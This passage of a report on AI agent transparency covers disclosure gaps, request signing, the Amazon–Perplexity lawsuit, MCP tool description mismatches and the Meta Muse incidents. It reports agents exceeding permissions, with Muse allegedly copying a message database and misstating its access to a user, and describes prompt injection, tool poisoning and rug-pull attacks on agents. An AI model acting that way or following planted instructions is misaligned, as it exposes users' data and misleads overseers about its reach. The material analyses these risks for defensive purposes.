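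But a Breeze agent could follow a planted instruction in an email and overwrite the wrong customer's record. Every control in the SOC 2 report could still work as intended, because the agent would be using a valid credential and a tool it was allowed to use. Measuring how often an agent makes this mistake requires running it on emails of that kind and counting the failures. HubSpot also reported that the security firm PacketLabs had carried out *penetration testing*, in which hired specialists try to break into a system. HubSpot didn't give the method or the results, so a customer can't tell whether PacketLabs tried planted instructions.

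### How much the counts can support

An empty field is weak evidence that a developer did no testing. Companies may run tests and keep the results to themselves, or share them with large customers under a confidentiality agreement. The researchers searched in English and Mandarin, so they could have missed documents in other languages. Only one of the five Chinese agents had a documented safety framework, but the researchers note that the other developers may have frameworks they don't publish.

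The companies could have filled many of the gaps. Only 23% had responded by the time of publication, and four of the 30 gave substantive comments. The others may have had nothing to add or may not have thought a reply worth the time, and the researchers had no way to tell which.

Filled fields also call for caution, because Staufer and colleagues did not test how the agents behave, although they opened accounts and tried demos where they could. If a developer wrote that its agent asks before every payment, the survey recorded that claim whether or not it was always true. The average entry is 14 words long, so one vague sentence can be enough for a field to count as full.

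Some entries, such as the one on Codex's traces, are also out of date. The selection favours large companies and popular products, and agents from little-known start-ups might be better or worse documented.

The gaps can still harm buyers. A hospital choosing between two agents can't rely on tests it can't see, even if both developers did them thoroughly. Of the 30 agents, 25 have no published safety results. That figure is relevant to the hospital's choice, but it doesn't measure how many companies test.

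Almost all the agents run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so a business deploying one also depends on what the model's developer discloses. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic survey, scores those developers on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The researchers added indicators and companies between the two editions, so the fall does not mean that every company became more secretive. The companies were especially reluctant to disclose how people use their models after release and with what effects. This information matters for agents because the harm from a badly designed tool appears only once people use it. But the survey scores companies on their main models, so a high score reveals little about any particular agent's permissions.

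### Whether agents say what they are

In the earlier example, Dana received a message without knowing that an AI assistant had written it. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation of whether the agent tells users or third parties by default that they are dealing with an AI. They summarise this as most agents not disclosing it. That slightly overstates the finding, because an agent may introduce itself as an AI even though no document mentions it. Enterprise platforms generally leave disclosure to the business that deploys the agent, which may not know it has this responsibility or may prefer that its customers think a person wrote to them. Only three agents support watermarks in the images or other media they generate.

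Websites face a similar problem. When a browser requests a page, it sends a *user-agent string*, a line of text that names the browser and the operating system. A website can use this string to recognise an agent, but only if the agent's developer puts the agent's name there. Anyone can put any name in the string, so some developers also publish the range of internet addresses their agents connect from. A site can then check whether a visitor using an agent's name connects from one of those addresses.

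Seven of the 30 agents had both a stable string and published addresses. Six others used strings like Google Chrome's and connected from home or local addresses, so their traffic resembled a person's. The resemblance may sometimes be unintentional. Many browsers, including Comet, are built on the same open-source code as Chrome and send a similar string unless the developer changes it, and software on a user's laptop connects from the user's address. Other developers openly want their agents to pass as people. Browser Use, for example, advertises that its agent gets past bot-blocking systems and browses "like a human".

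Sites have also long used a file called *robots.txt* to list the pages that automated visitors should leave alone, but compliance is voluntary. The developers of six agents say that their crawlers, the programs that collect pages in bulk, respect the file, but agents that act for a particular user often ignore it. Perplexity defends this by comparing an AI assistant to a human one, who wouldn't consult robots.txt before looking something up for an employer. The comparison is reasonable for a single page that a user asked for, but less convincing for bulk collection. The internet company Cloudflare has reported that Perplexity also used undeclared crawlers that identified themselves as ordinary browsers to get around blocks.

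### How an agent signs its requests

Only one of the 30 agents, ChatGPT Agent, gave websites a way to verify its identity that an impostor can't simply copy. It signs its requests according to a technical standard called HTTP Message Signatures, which works roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI creates two matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key.
2. Before the agent requests a page, its software takes certain parts of the request, such as the name of the website, and combines them with details such as the time and a label for the key.
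3. The software runs this text and the private key through a mathematical procedure. The result is the signature, a string of characters that nobody can feasibly produce without the private key.
4. The agent sends the request with two extra lines. One lists what the signature covers, and the other contains the signature itself.
5. The website rebuilds the same text from the request it received and uses the public key to check the signature against it.
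6. If they match, the site knows that the request came from a holder of OpenAI's private key and that nobody altered the signed parts on the way. It can then admit the agent, restrict it or turn it away.

The signature identifies the agent but doesn't show who it is working for, what that person allowed, or whether they approved this step. It wouldn't help Dana, because it goes to a website's server and not to the person who reads the message. A website's operator can't conclude anything from a missing signature, since ordinary visitors don't sign their requests.

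ChatGPT Agent can sign its requests more easily than many of its rivals can, because it runs on OpenAI's own computers and the private key never has to leave the company. If Perplexity put such a key into every copy of Comet, somebody could extract it and use it to sign another program's requests. Perplexity could instead sign requests on its servers, but Comet would then have to contact those servers before each request.

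A developer may also have a commercial reason to avoid signing, because a site that can reliably recognise an agent can reliably block it.

### Amazon and Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products would not be allowed to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block Comet's assistant.

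Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges that it put up a technical barrier against Comet on 19 August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that evaded it. Amazon also alleges that a Perplexity representative denied that Comet was "agentic", although the company advertised it as such.

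Amazon mainly argues that a business should know when software is acting for a customer and should be able to refuse it. In September 2026, an Amazon spokesperson discussing a different agent compared the situation to food delivery apps and the restaurants they take orders for. Amazon (2025) also raised security in a letter to Perplexity the month before the lawsuit, citing a press report that Comet had opened an obvious phishing email, visited the fraudulent site and asked its user for their bank login.

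Perplexity replied that customers should be free to choose their own assistant. In a post quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), it called Amazon's threat "litigious bullying". Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) reports the company's statement that users' credentials stay on their own devices and never reach its servers. Perplexity also questioned Amazon's motives. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports its remark that agents don't look at the advertising on Amazon's pages, and Amazon has its own shopping assistants.

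Both companies clearly have money at stake, but that doesn't make either argument wrong. Perplexity's appeal to user choice is a good reason to let people shop with an agent but a poor reason to hide it, since a customer could equally choose an agent that identifies itself. Perplexity's stronger reply is that Amazon had already said it would turn Comet away, so identifying Comet in its user-agent string would have ended the service. The companies therefore disagree less about honesty than about whether a shop may refuse an agent that its customer has sent.

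In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept Comet out of Amazon while the case continued. The case depended on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* quotes Chesney's finding of strong evidence that Comet entered accounts with the user's permission "but without authorization by Amazon". The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put it on hold within days, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

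The Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and three other organisations then filed a brief supporting Perplexity (Electronic Frontier Foundation, 2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union also asked the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*).

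On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. McCarthy (2026) explains the reasoning in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. The law applies to whoever "accesses" a computer, and the judges held that Comet's assistant is a tool, not a person. They found that the user had accessed Amazon, through the user's own computer, so Perplexity had probably not broken this law. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make criminals of ordinary users of agents.

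The court ruled only on the meaning of "access" on the facts before it, and left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds. In a footnote, it added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with its users. A customer who sends an agent to Amazon may therefore be breaking a contract even if the agent's developer isn't breaking any hacking law.

Eric Goldman, who published McCarthy's analysis on his blog with his own comments, thinks the decision invites courts to look more closely at how much a developer helps its users' agents. If the developer did enough, a court would treat it as the one acting, but it is unclear how much is enough. Goldman recalls that Ticketmaster successfully sued a company that gave ticket brokers software for buying up seats. As he understands it, the company also relayed the brokers' requests through its own internet addresses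 so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. On this view, a case could depend on what runs on the user's machine and what runs on the developer's servers, which outsiders can rarely see.

Amazon asked the court to reconsider. According to MLex (2026), it argued that the decision weakened website owners' ability to set the terms on which potentially destructive agents enter their systems. The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

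Amazon then changed its approach. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relied more on contract law than on hacking law. In it, Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. If Amazon can prove that the servers did more than Perplexity admitted, that might weaken the finding that only the user accessed Amazon.

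The day before, Amazon had begun to block Muse, an assistant from Meta. Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said when it launched Muse that the agent can use stored passwords without seeing them. If Muse doesn't identify itself, a large site like Amazon can evidently recognise some agents by other means, but a small shop may not have the staff or software to do so.

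Perplexity asked the district court to dismiss the amended complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On 1 December the judge dismissed some of Amazon's claims but let those about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The Ninth Circuit's ruling on "access" left open whether an agent must tell a website what it is.

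## Whether plugins and connectors do what their descriptions say

Users know a third-party connector mainly through what its operator has written about it. The tool definition, privacy policy and any safety labels make up its *declared behaviour*. Its *actual behaviour* is what the code does when it runs, including which data it sends and to whom.

A tool's description and its behavior can differ without any bad intent. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, give the example of a weather tool that also stores the city's name, updates a user profile and reports the query to an analytics service. The developer may only have wanted to make better recommendations. But if the description mentions only weather, a user who asks whether it will rain cannot know that the tool keeps a history of the places he asks about.

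### Why descriptions matter more here than in ordinary apps

People who install a phone app can often make up for a poor description by looking at the screens, reading reviews and becoming suspicious if a torch app wants their contacts. In MCP, as Shi and colleagues point out, a language model reads the description and has to choose a tool without seeing its code. According to *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), the chance that a model picks a tool depends mostly on how closely the description matches the request. A developer who exaggerates can therefore draw calls away from a competitor who describes a similar tool honestly.

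The user often can't correct the mistake, because an approval prompt may show only the tool's name and a summary of the call. The employee in the earlier example might have known from experience that his calendar service emails everyone when a meeting moves, but he would have had to read the description to notice that it left this out.

### Plugins and custom GPTs

*LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023), written soon after OpenAI launched plugins, lists ways that plugins, users and the platform could attack one another. The researchers looked for examples in OpenAI's plugin store and found plugins that made such attacks possible, including some that asked for credentials to the users' remote machines. A plugin that manages servers may need those credentials, and the researchers did not show that any developer had misused them or establish how common abuse was.

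A custom GPT can contact outside services through *Actions*, each with a specification that lists the data it accepts. Jaff, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Exposure from LLM Apps*, collected about 119,000 GPTs with about 2,600 different Actions. They used a language model to classify the data each Action asked for and to look for the same data in its privacy policy. Only 5.8% of the Actions had a policy that clearly disclosed what they collected. Some Actions collected passwords, which OpenAI's rules prohibited.

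However, both texts in that comparison were declarations. A specification shows what data an Action requests, but not what the company's server does with it afterwards, so the true gap could have been wider than the researchers measured.

### MCP servers: descriptions against code

Many developers of MCP servers publish their code, which lets researchers compare a description with the program behind it. Shi and colleagues took 2,214 servers written in Python, the most common language for them, and extracted 19,200 tools. Their program, DCIChecker, examined each tool in four steps:

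1. It collected the text that a model would see: the tool's name, parameters and description.
2. It collected the tool's code, followed calls to other functions in the same project up to three levels deep, and noted sensitive operations such as network requests.
3. It asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether the description and the code were consistent, and asked separately whether they were inconsistent.
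4. If the two answers differed, it gave the model both explanations and asked for a final decision.

Both questions were needed because the wording had a large effect. On 400 tools that the researchers labelled by hand, the first question alone flagged 47% of the inconsistent ones. The second flagged all of them, but about a fifth of the tools it flagged were actually consistent.

Of the 19,200 tools, 2,170 had no description. The researchers suspect that some developers don't know that the Python software kit copies the description from a comment in the code by default, so a tool without a comment is published without a description. Among the remaining 17,030 tools, DCIChecker found 1,907 (11.2%) whose descriptions didn't match the code. These tools appeared in 775 servers, 35% of the total.

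The most common fault, found in 35.4% of the inconsistent tools, was describing features that the code lacked. This can waste a user's time, but some cases were more serious. One tool for placing orders on a trading exchange was described as requiring the user to confirm each order, but its code submitted orders immediately. A tool that supposedly converted PDF files on the user's own machine uploaded them to an outside service. Another, described as simply echoing its input, added a secret key to its reply.

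Undeclared side effects such as uploads, changed files or heavy use of resources were the main fault in 24.8% of the inconsistent tools, which is about 470 tools, or nearly 3% of those with a description. Hidden uploads are therefore much rarer than the figure of 35% of servers suggests, because that figure also covers exaggerated descriptions. The 183 servers with three or more inconsistent tools each accounted for 60% of the cases.

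DCIChecker makes mistakes too. In the hand-labelled sample of 200 tools it had flagged and 200 it had cleared, eight were wrongly flagged and five wrongly cleared. From this sample, Shi and colleagues calculate that the program finds 97% of inconsistencies, but that figure is too high for the whole collection, where cleared tools outnumber flagged ones by about eight to one. If 5 in every 200 cleared tools across the collection were inconsistent, DCIChecker missed about 380 and found roughly five in six of all inconsistent tools. The true share of inconsistent tools would then be nearer 13% than 11%, though this estimate is rough because it is based on only five errors.

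Buyers can't rely on ordinary security scanners to find these faults. Agent Scan, which is made for agents and MCP servers, flagged 50 of the 197 tools that the researchers confirmed as inconsistent. Semgrep, a general tool for analysing code, flagged five. Neither is designed to compare descriptions with code, so a clean result is no evidence that a description is accurate.

A study of this kind also requires access to the code. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, found that MCP's official public list grew from 16,548 to 24,135 servers over 39 days in July and August 2026. In that time, servers available only as remote services overtook those that users install on their own machines, by 49.7% to 43.6%. Outsiders can read a remote server's code only if its operator publishes it, and even then they can't easily tell whether the published version is the one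 in use.

### Skills and excessive permissions

A *skill* is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. A skill can use whatever permissions the agent has, so a skill for tidying documents may also be able to read mail. Its description might be accurate about the tidying but omit the other things the skill does.

*SkillScope* (2026) reports a search of 68,312 skills for actions beyond what the user's task required. The researchers identified 8,328 candidates and confirmed 6,590, or 9.6% of all the skills. Typical faults included reading sensitive data unnecessarily and sending out more information than the task required. The excess was in the written instructions of 5,541 confirmed skills and in the code of 1,498 (some had both). A reviewer who scanned only the code would therefore have missed most of them.

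Marketplaces mostly check whether plugins are malicious, which is a narrower question than whether they do what their descriptions say. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) studied the authority that skills receive on installation. Every skill with a threat verdict had at least medium exposure, meaning it could do a fair amount of damage, but at the two highest levels of exposure, benign skills outnumbered flagged ones by four to one. A careless skill with access to everything can pass a review for malice, and an attacker who finds a way to steer it gains the same access. A skill's header can list tools that the agent may use without asking, but only about one in eight skills with a readable header listed any, so the header rarely helps a user judge what a skill needs.

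Even a complete list of permissions wouldn't establish what the user has agreed to. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) describes a test in which an agent was allowed to read its conversation history and send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent had earlier read a GitHub issue containing a planted instruction. That instruction re-entered the prompt through the history and named a recipient for the retrieved information. The agent had permission to use both functions, but the user had never agreed to send that information to that person.

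Counts of bad skills may be too low because the worst ones disappear. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) reports that 17.3% of the skills gathered in December 2025 were no longer online when they were analysed. It suggests that these probably included a disproportionate number of malicious skills, removed by platforms or users. It also compares skills with early browser extensions, about a quarter of which asked for dangerous permissions, and notes that browser makers tightened their controls only after serious incidents.

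### Tool annotations

MCP lets a server attach *annotations* to a tool. These are short labels that describe the tool's behaviour. A March post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) explains the four main annotations and what a harness should assume when one is missing.

| Annotation | What it indicates | Assumption if missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | It may change things |
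| destructiveHint | Its changes may delete or overwrite, not just add | They may |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call has no further effect | It may have one |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside people or systems | It does |

A harness can use the labels to decide when to interrupt the user. It might run a read-only tool without asking but show a warning before running a destructive one. A false label can therefore do more harm than a missing one. If a server's operator marks a tool as read-only and the tool deletes files, the harness may skip the prompt that would have let the user stop it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the current specification, therefore requires harnesses to treat these labels, which it calls annotations, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. This rule is a "MUST", unlike much of the protocol's safety advice.

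An honest developer can also get an annotation wrong. The calendar company that forgot to mention that its tool emails attendees might mark the tool as closed to the outside world, and the annotation would have the same error as the description.

MCP's designers argued about whether annotations were worth having. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of its creators, asked how a harness could use an annotation that it couldn't trust, and another contributor, Basil Hosmer, wanted harnesses to ignore annotations from untrusted servers. They compromised by calling every annotation a hint and leaving its weight up to each harness. This works reasonably well for a company that runs both the harness and the servers. For everyone else, according to the March post, most harnesses treat a server as trusted once the user installs it, even though the user may not have read any of its descriptions.

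Many servers don't provide annotations. Afsar drew 400 servers at random from the installable part of the official list and tried to start each one once, without credentials or repairs. The 195 that started offered 2,766 tools in total. Every tool had a correctly formed list of parameters, but 58.8% had no annotations. Among the 194 servers with at least one tool, 72 annotated all their tools and 122 annotated none. In a hand-picked group of well-known servers, 41.5% of tools had no annotations, so studies of popular servers give too favourable a picture. Afsar checked only whether annotations existed, not whether they were true.

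Users seldom see the labels even when developers supply them. According to the Model Context Protocol post, no harness displayed them in its approval prompts in March 2026. The post also warns that a label on one tool can't show the risk of combining it with others. A tool that searches mail is fairly safe by itself but riskier in a session that also has a tool for sending data out.

### What the directories check

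Anthropic and OpenAI both run directories of connectors and set conditions for entry. Anthropic's 2025 directory policy required each description to match what the tool does, and required read-only and destructive hints where they applied. OpenAI's guidelines for app developers, from the end of 2025, were similar but also required a published privacy policy. OpenAI warned that wrong or missing labels were a common reason for rejection. It locked tool names and descriptions after publication, and developers had to resubmit the app to change them.

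These rules close some of the gaps. They make optional labels compulsory, and a reviewer with a test account can check whether a supposedly read-only tool changes a calendar. But the reviewer sees only the tool's output and visible effects, so they couldn't tell if the operator's server also copied each request to an advertising company.

A listing in the official MCP registry is much weaker evidence. In Afsar's random sample, 37.5% of servers never started, for reasons other than missing credentials. The registry was gaining about 195 servers a day, too many for a small team to review by hand. Shi and colleagues recommend that registries ask developers for evidence that descriptions match the code, show the result to users and reject clear mismatches. Because so few servers account for most of the cases, even a partial check could remove a large share of them.

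### Hidden instructions in descriptions

A tool's description can match its code and still be dangerous. Tool definitions become part of the prompt, so a connector's operator can put instructions for the model in them. Security researchers call this *tool poisoning*. Once the definition is in the prompt, the instructions could influence how the model uses a different tool, even if it never calls the poisoned one. A user who sees only a harmless name in the approval prompt can't see the instructions.

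Comparing descriptions with code doesn't reliably catch this, because the code may match the rest of the description. Somebody has to read the description's text or screen it with software. Showing users the full definition before they approve it would help careful users, but few people will read thousands of words about tools before asking an assistant to do something as simple as moving a meeting.

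### Changes after approval

A tool can change after it has been approved. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for securing MCP tools, describes what it calls a *rug pull*, in which a provider changes what an approved tool does without asking for consent again. In its example, a tool named "Daily Wallpaper v1.0" first supplies wallpaper. Its provider later alters it to search the user's documents for financial terms and upload the files it finds, but keeps the name and version number so that the harness won't ask for consent again.

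The attack works because harnesses tend to record that the user approved a tool, but not what the tool's definition contained. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that harnesses did not alert users when a definition changed, and that an operator can also change a tool's code without changing its definition. DZone reports that Microsoft's security team described a similar attack in June 2026, in which each call looked normal on its own because only the tool's description had changed.

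The Model Context Protocol (MCP) recommends that servers notify only subscribed harnesses when their tool lists change, but it doesn't require this. An operator who wants to hide a change can choose not to send the notice.

Nobody seems to know how often malicious changes happen. *Exposed by Design* (2026), an audit of internet-facing MCP servers, notes that the formal description of rug pulls came without large-scale data. The nearest measurement covers ordinary changes to the short descriptions of servers in the public registry, which are limited to 100 characters. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the registry for 88.6 days. About 3.3% of servers changed their description within 30 days, and 11.9% changed something in their entry. Bharti stresses that the data don't include the definitions that a model reads, so these figures can't show how quickly tools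 change.

Bharti recommends checking an entry again as soon as its text changes, and occasionally rechecking the whole registry. Re-examining the 5% of servers that had changed most in the past would have caught only about 20% of the later description changes among servers already on the list. Most servers had never changed before, so their history could not be used to predict a change.

### Fixing, hashing and signing a definition

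A harness can detect a changed definition with a *hash function*, which turns text of any length into a short string. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a string usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the text produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that produce the same one.

Suppose the calendar company offers this tool:

```
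name:         move_event
version:      1.0.0
description:  Moves a calendar event to a new time.
parameters:   event_id, new_start, new_end
```

The protection then works as follows:

1. The company fixes the version. It promises that "1.0.0" will always refer to exactly this text, and agrees with harness developers on a standard layout, because even an extra space would change the hash.
2. It computes the hash of the definition.
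3. It signs the hash with its private key, much as ChatGPT Agent signs its requests to websites, and publishes the matching public key.
4. When the user approves the tool, the harness checks the signature and stores the hash and the public key.
5. Each time the harness fetches the definition again, it computes a new hash and compares it with the stored one before passing the text to the model. If they differ, it holds the tool back and shows the user what has changed.

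The natural time to make the comparison in the last step is now whenever the harness fetches the list of tools. People often describe it as happening on each connection, but the July 2026 version of MCP removed the opening handshake and the sessions that used to mark a connection, according to Model Context Protocol.

The table shows how the check would turn out in four situations.

| What happened | Hash | Signature | What the harness should do |
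|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | Same | Valid | Carry on |
| The company published a reworded version 1.0.1 | Different | Valid | Ask the user again |
| Someone without the company's key altered the text | Different | Invalid | Refuse the tool |
| The company changed its server to copy every event to an advertiser | Same | Valid | Carry on, because it can't detect the change |

The second situation will be the most common, and it makes the alerts hard to use. trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description*, a practitioner's guide, gives the example of a routine update from version 1.4.2 to 1.5.0 in which the maintainer rewords three descriptions. The hashes change just as they would in an attack. If users see such alerts every week, many will start dismissing them without reading them. A harness that displays only the altered words gives users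 a better chance of noticing a malicious change.

Harness developers can do most of this without waiting for the operators of connectors. A harness can compute and store a hash of the definition it received when the user approved the tool. Only the signature, which distinguishes a change by the company from a change by somebody else, requires the operator's help. A directory could also publish the hash of the text it reviewed, so that users could check that they received the same text. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) includes the hash of a tool's description and the date of its last review in its proposed inventory for agents.

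MCP doesn't require any of these steps. SEP-1766, a proposal to make servers publish a SHA-256 hash for every tool, was still open on 1 May 2026, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design note from a project that had already built similar checks. The specification released in July 2026 lists a tool's name, description, parameters and several optional fields, but has no field for a version, hash or signature.

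A matching hash proves only that the text hasn't changed since the user approved it. A description that was already misleading or poisoned at that point would still pass every later check. The hash also proves nothing about the code unless it covers the code too.

When a connector runs on the user's own machine, the user can be sure of running exactly what the publisher signed. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) describes a signed release that includes the server's code and the other software it depends on. But the signature also covers any hidden routine in the program, so somebody still needs to read the code. That person's findings remain valid until the hash changes.

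With a remote connector, the user receives the tool's definition but not its program. The calendar company could replace its software an hour after a review, and proving that a remote machine is running a particular program requires special hardware. Under the July version of MCP, any request can also go to any of an operator's machines, so two calls to the same tool, a minute apart and with the same hash, might run different code.

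## What should be disclosed about capabilities and permissions

A user who connects an assistant to her mail wants to know what the whole system can do there, and checks on a single tool's definition don't settle that. Even the simple question "What can it do?" has at least four different answers:

- Its *capability* is what the system is able to do with its model and tools together.
- Its *permission* is what its credentials and settings allow.
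- Its *approval rule* determines which permitted actions need a person's agreement first.
- Its *observed use* is what it has actually done over some period.

Suppose a purchasing manager has an assistant with tools for reading and sending mail. Its credential covers her own mailbox, and it asks her before sending anything. In October it read 400 messages and sent 12. The tools, the credential's scope, the confirmation step and the amount of use can each change while the other three stay the same.

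| Change in November | What is different | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The developer switches to a model that can read photographed documents | Capability: the assistant can now make sense of the scanned contracts in her attachments | The credential already covered attachments, the assistant still asks before sending, and no task has involved a scan yet |
| The IT department extends the credential to her team's shared mailbox | Permission | The model and tools are the same, the assistant still asks, and it hasn't opened the shared mailbox |
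| She clicks "always allow" when it asks to send a message | Approval rule | The model, tools and credential are the same, and it still sends about 12 messages a month |
| She goes on holiday and has it answer routine enquiries | Observed use: it sends 300 messages | The model, tools and credential are the same, and she approves each message on her phone |

Changes to an assistant's capabilities and permissions can come from the developer, the IT department, the user or the work itself. A developer's notice at release can therefore describe the assistant's capabilities fairly well, but not the permissions a particular company will grant or the options a particular user will select.

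### How Muse gave away a home address

Meta launched Muse, the assistant that Amazon later blocked, in the United States on 8 September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that works on its own virtual computer in Meta's cloud, where it can send email, fill in forms and negotiate for its user. Users choose whether Muse may only read their mail or also send it. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), they can also limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period. A separate program called Sentinel checks whatever leaves the virtual computer. SiliconANGLE reports that Sentinel looks for an existing policy that authorises the action and prompts the user only if it finds none.

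Later that month Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Muse sell his keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that within a day Muse accepted an offer, agreed to a pickup, gave the buyer Robb's home address and, when the buyer arrived late at night, sent him "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb was out and knew nothing about the arrangement.

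TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* reported that Muse had shared the address without permission. Robb later learned that he had technically given permission by choosing "always allow" when he first let Muse access his Marketplace profile. A longer version of the AP story on the Utah news site KSL adds that the profile included his pickup address in a template for replying to buyers. But Robb had assumed that Muse would check with him before sharing the address or accepting an offer, whatever he had clicked.

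So the permission existed, but Robb misunderstood which data it covered and the approval rule that came with it. If SiliconANGLE's description of Sentinel is right, "always allow" was probably the kind of policy Sentinel checks for, and the safeguard may have worked as Meta designed it.

Robb's assumption was reasonable. At launch, Meta promised that Muse checks with the user before "sensitive actions like sending an email or making a purchase". A message to a buyer is much like an email, and most people would call their home address sensitive. Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026), published in November, is more precise. Purchases always need approval, but users can let Muse do other tasks without asking, for as long as they choose. However, the page opens with a general assurance that Muse gets the user's approval before doing anything like sending an email, so someone who read only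 that part would make the same mistake as Robb.

The press accounts don't reproduce the permission screen Robb saw, so it's hard to judge how clearly Meta warned him. A useful warning would have been short: "If you choose 'always allow', Muse will accept offers and send buyers your home address without asking."

The same story describes a different kind of error with another item. Muse suggested to a buyer that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set, which Meta acknowledged was a mistake. If the minimum was only text for the model to follow, it was an *instruction*, and models sometimes fail to follow instructions. If the harness had blocked every lower offer, the minimum would have been a restriction on the agent's permissions. Users can easily confuse the two, so a disclosure should state which limits the software enforces and which depend on the model. Robb first tried an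 instruction, telling Muse in the chat not to agree to a pickup without checking with him. He later disconnected it from most of his apps, which removed its permission to use them.

Another complaint about Muse concerns whether it used access its user had not granted. Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data* reports that Muse gave Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., an article idea that drew on his private text messages. According to Muse's reply, it could read notifications on his Mac but had no access to his chat history. Aten then found that it was copying his message database and had reached row 187,462. He says he never gave Muse the disk access this required. A Meta spokesperson, quoted by the Los Angeles Times, says this access is "entirely opt-in" and requires users to switch on two separate settings.

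If Aten is right, Muse exceeded its permissions and Meta needs to repair the software. If Meta is right, Aten granted a permission without realising it and Meta needs a better notice. Either way, the agent gave him a wrong answer when he asked about its access. On its UK page, Meta recommends asking Muse what it has access to, but a list that the software generates directly from the settings and stored credentials would serve users better.

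### Proposals for documenting agents

Dutta and Moharir use the term *capability opacity* for the lack of a structured account of what a deployed agent can access, remember, change or delegate, and of what its records could later be used to prove. Their remedy, AgentRiskBOM, extends the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components. An ordinary bill of materials might show that an agent contains a browser library, but not whether the agent can email outsiders without approval. AgentRiskBOM adds fields for each tool's permissions and side effects, the scope of credentials, approval gates, memory, delegation and logs. A company can mark a field as unknown, and it can record a prompt's hash instead of the prompt itself.

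Dutta and Moharir filled in the inventory for 13 open-source agents, including AutoGPT and OpenHands. They covered three types of agent, and for each type they could complete more than three-quarters of the inventory on average. Seven of the 13 agents combined high autonomy with powerful tools. Dutta and Moharir treat this as a reason to review those agents first, not as a verdict on their safety. They also made 33 artificial changes to the inventories, such as adding a tool or removing an approval gate, and their software identified the type of every change. A business could use the software to see what an update would change, if someone had recorded the change in the inventory.

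In Dutta and Moharir's study, AgentRiskBOM exposed 100% of the risk categories, compared with 10.5% for an ordinary software inventory. This is their most striking figure, but it is less persuasive because they chose both the categories and AgentRiskBOM's fields, which almost guaranteed a high score.

*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a machine-readable file of rules that accompanies an agent. Each rule specifies who is acting, the action, the resource, the condition and one of three effects: allow, deny or require escalation. The purchasing manager's company could write a rule requiring the assistant to escalate before sending an attachment outside the company. Any exception needs a named approver, a justification and an expiry date. The card also specifies which events to log, and its validator rejects a card that would delete logs before the next scheduled review.

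Mavračić supplies cards for finance, healthcare and defence that pass the validator, which shows that the format can hold such rules but not that an agent would obey them. The rules become permissions when a harness enforces the card, but if the model merely reads it, they are instructions and have the same weakness as a minimum price in a chat.

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, ask companies for a claim that a test could refute. For a deployment D, they define the scope of the claim as

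S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

T is the degree of autonomy, on a scale from T0, where the agent can't act at all, to T4, where it acts within fixed limits and nobody approves its actions at the time. O is the setting in which the agent works. A⁺ and A⁻ are the permitted and prohibited classes of action, and C is the set of controls that contain it. The finished profile is

P(D) = {S(D), E, F, V, I}

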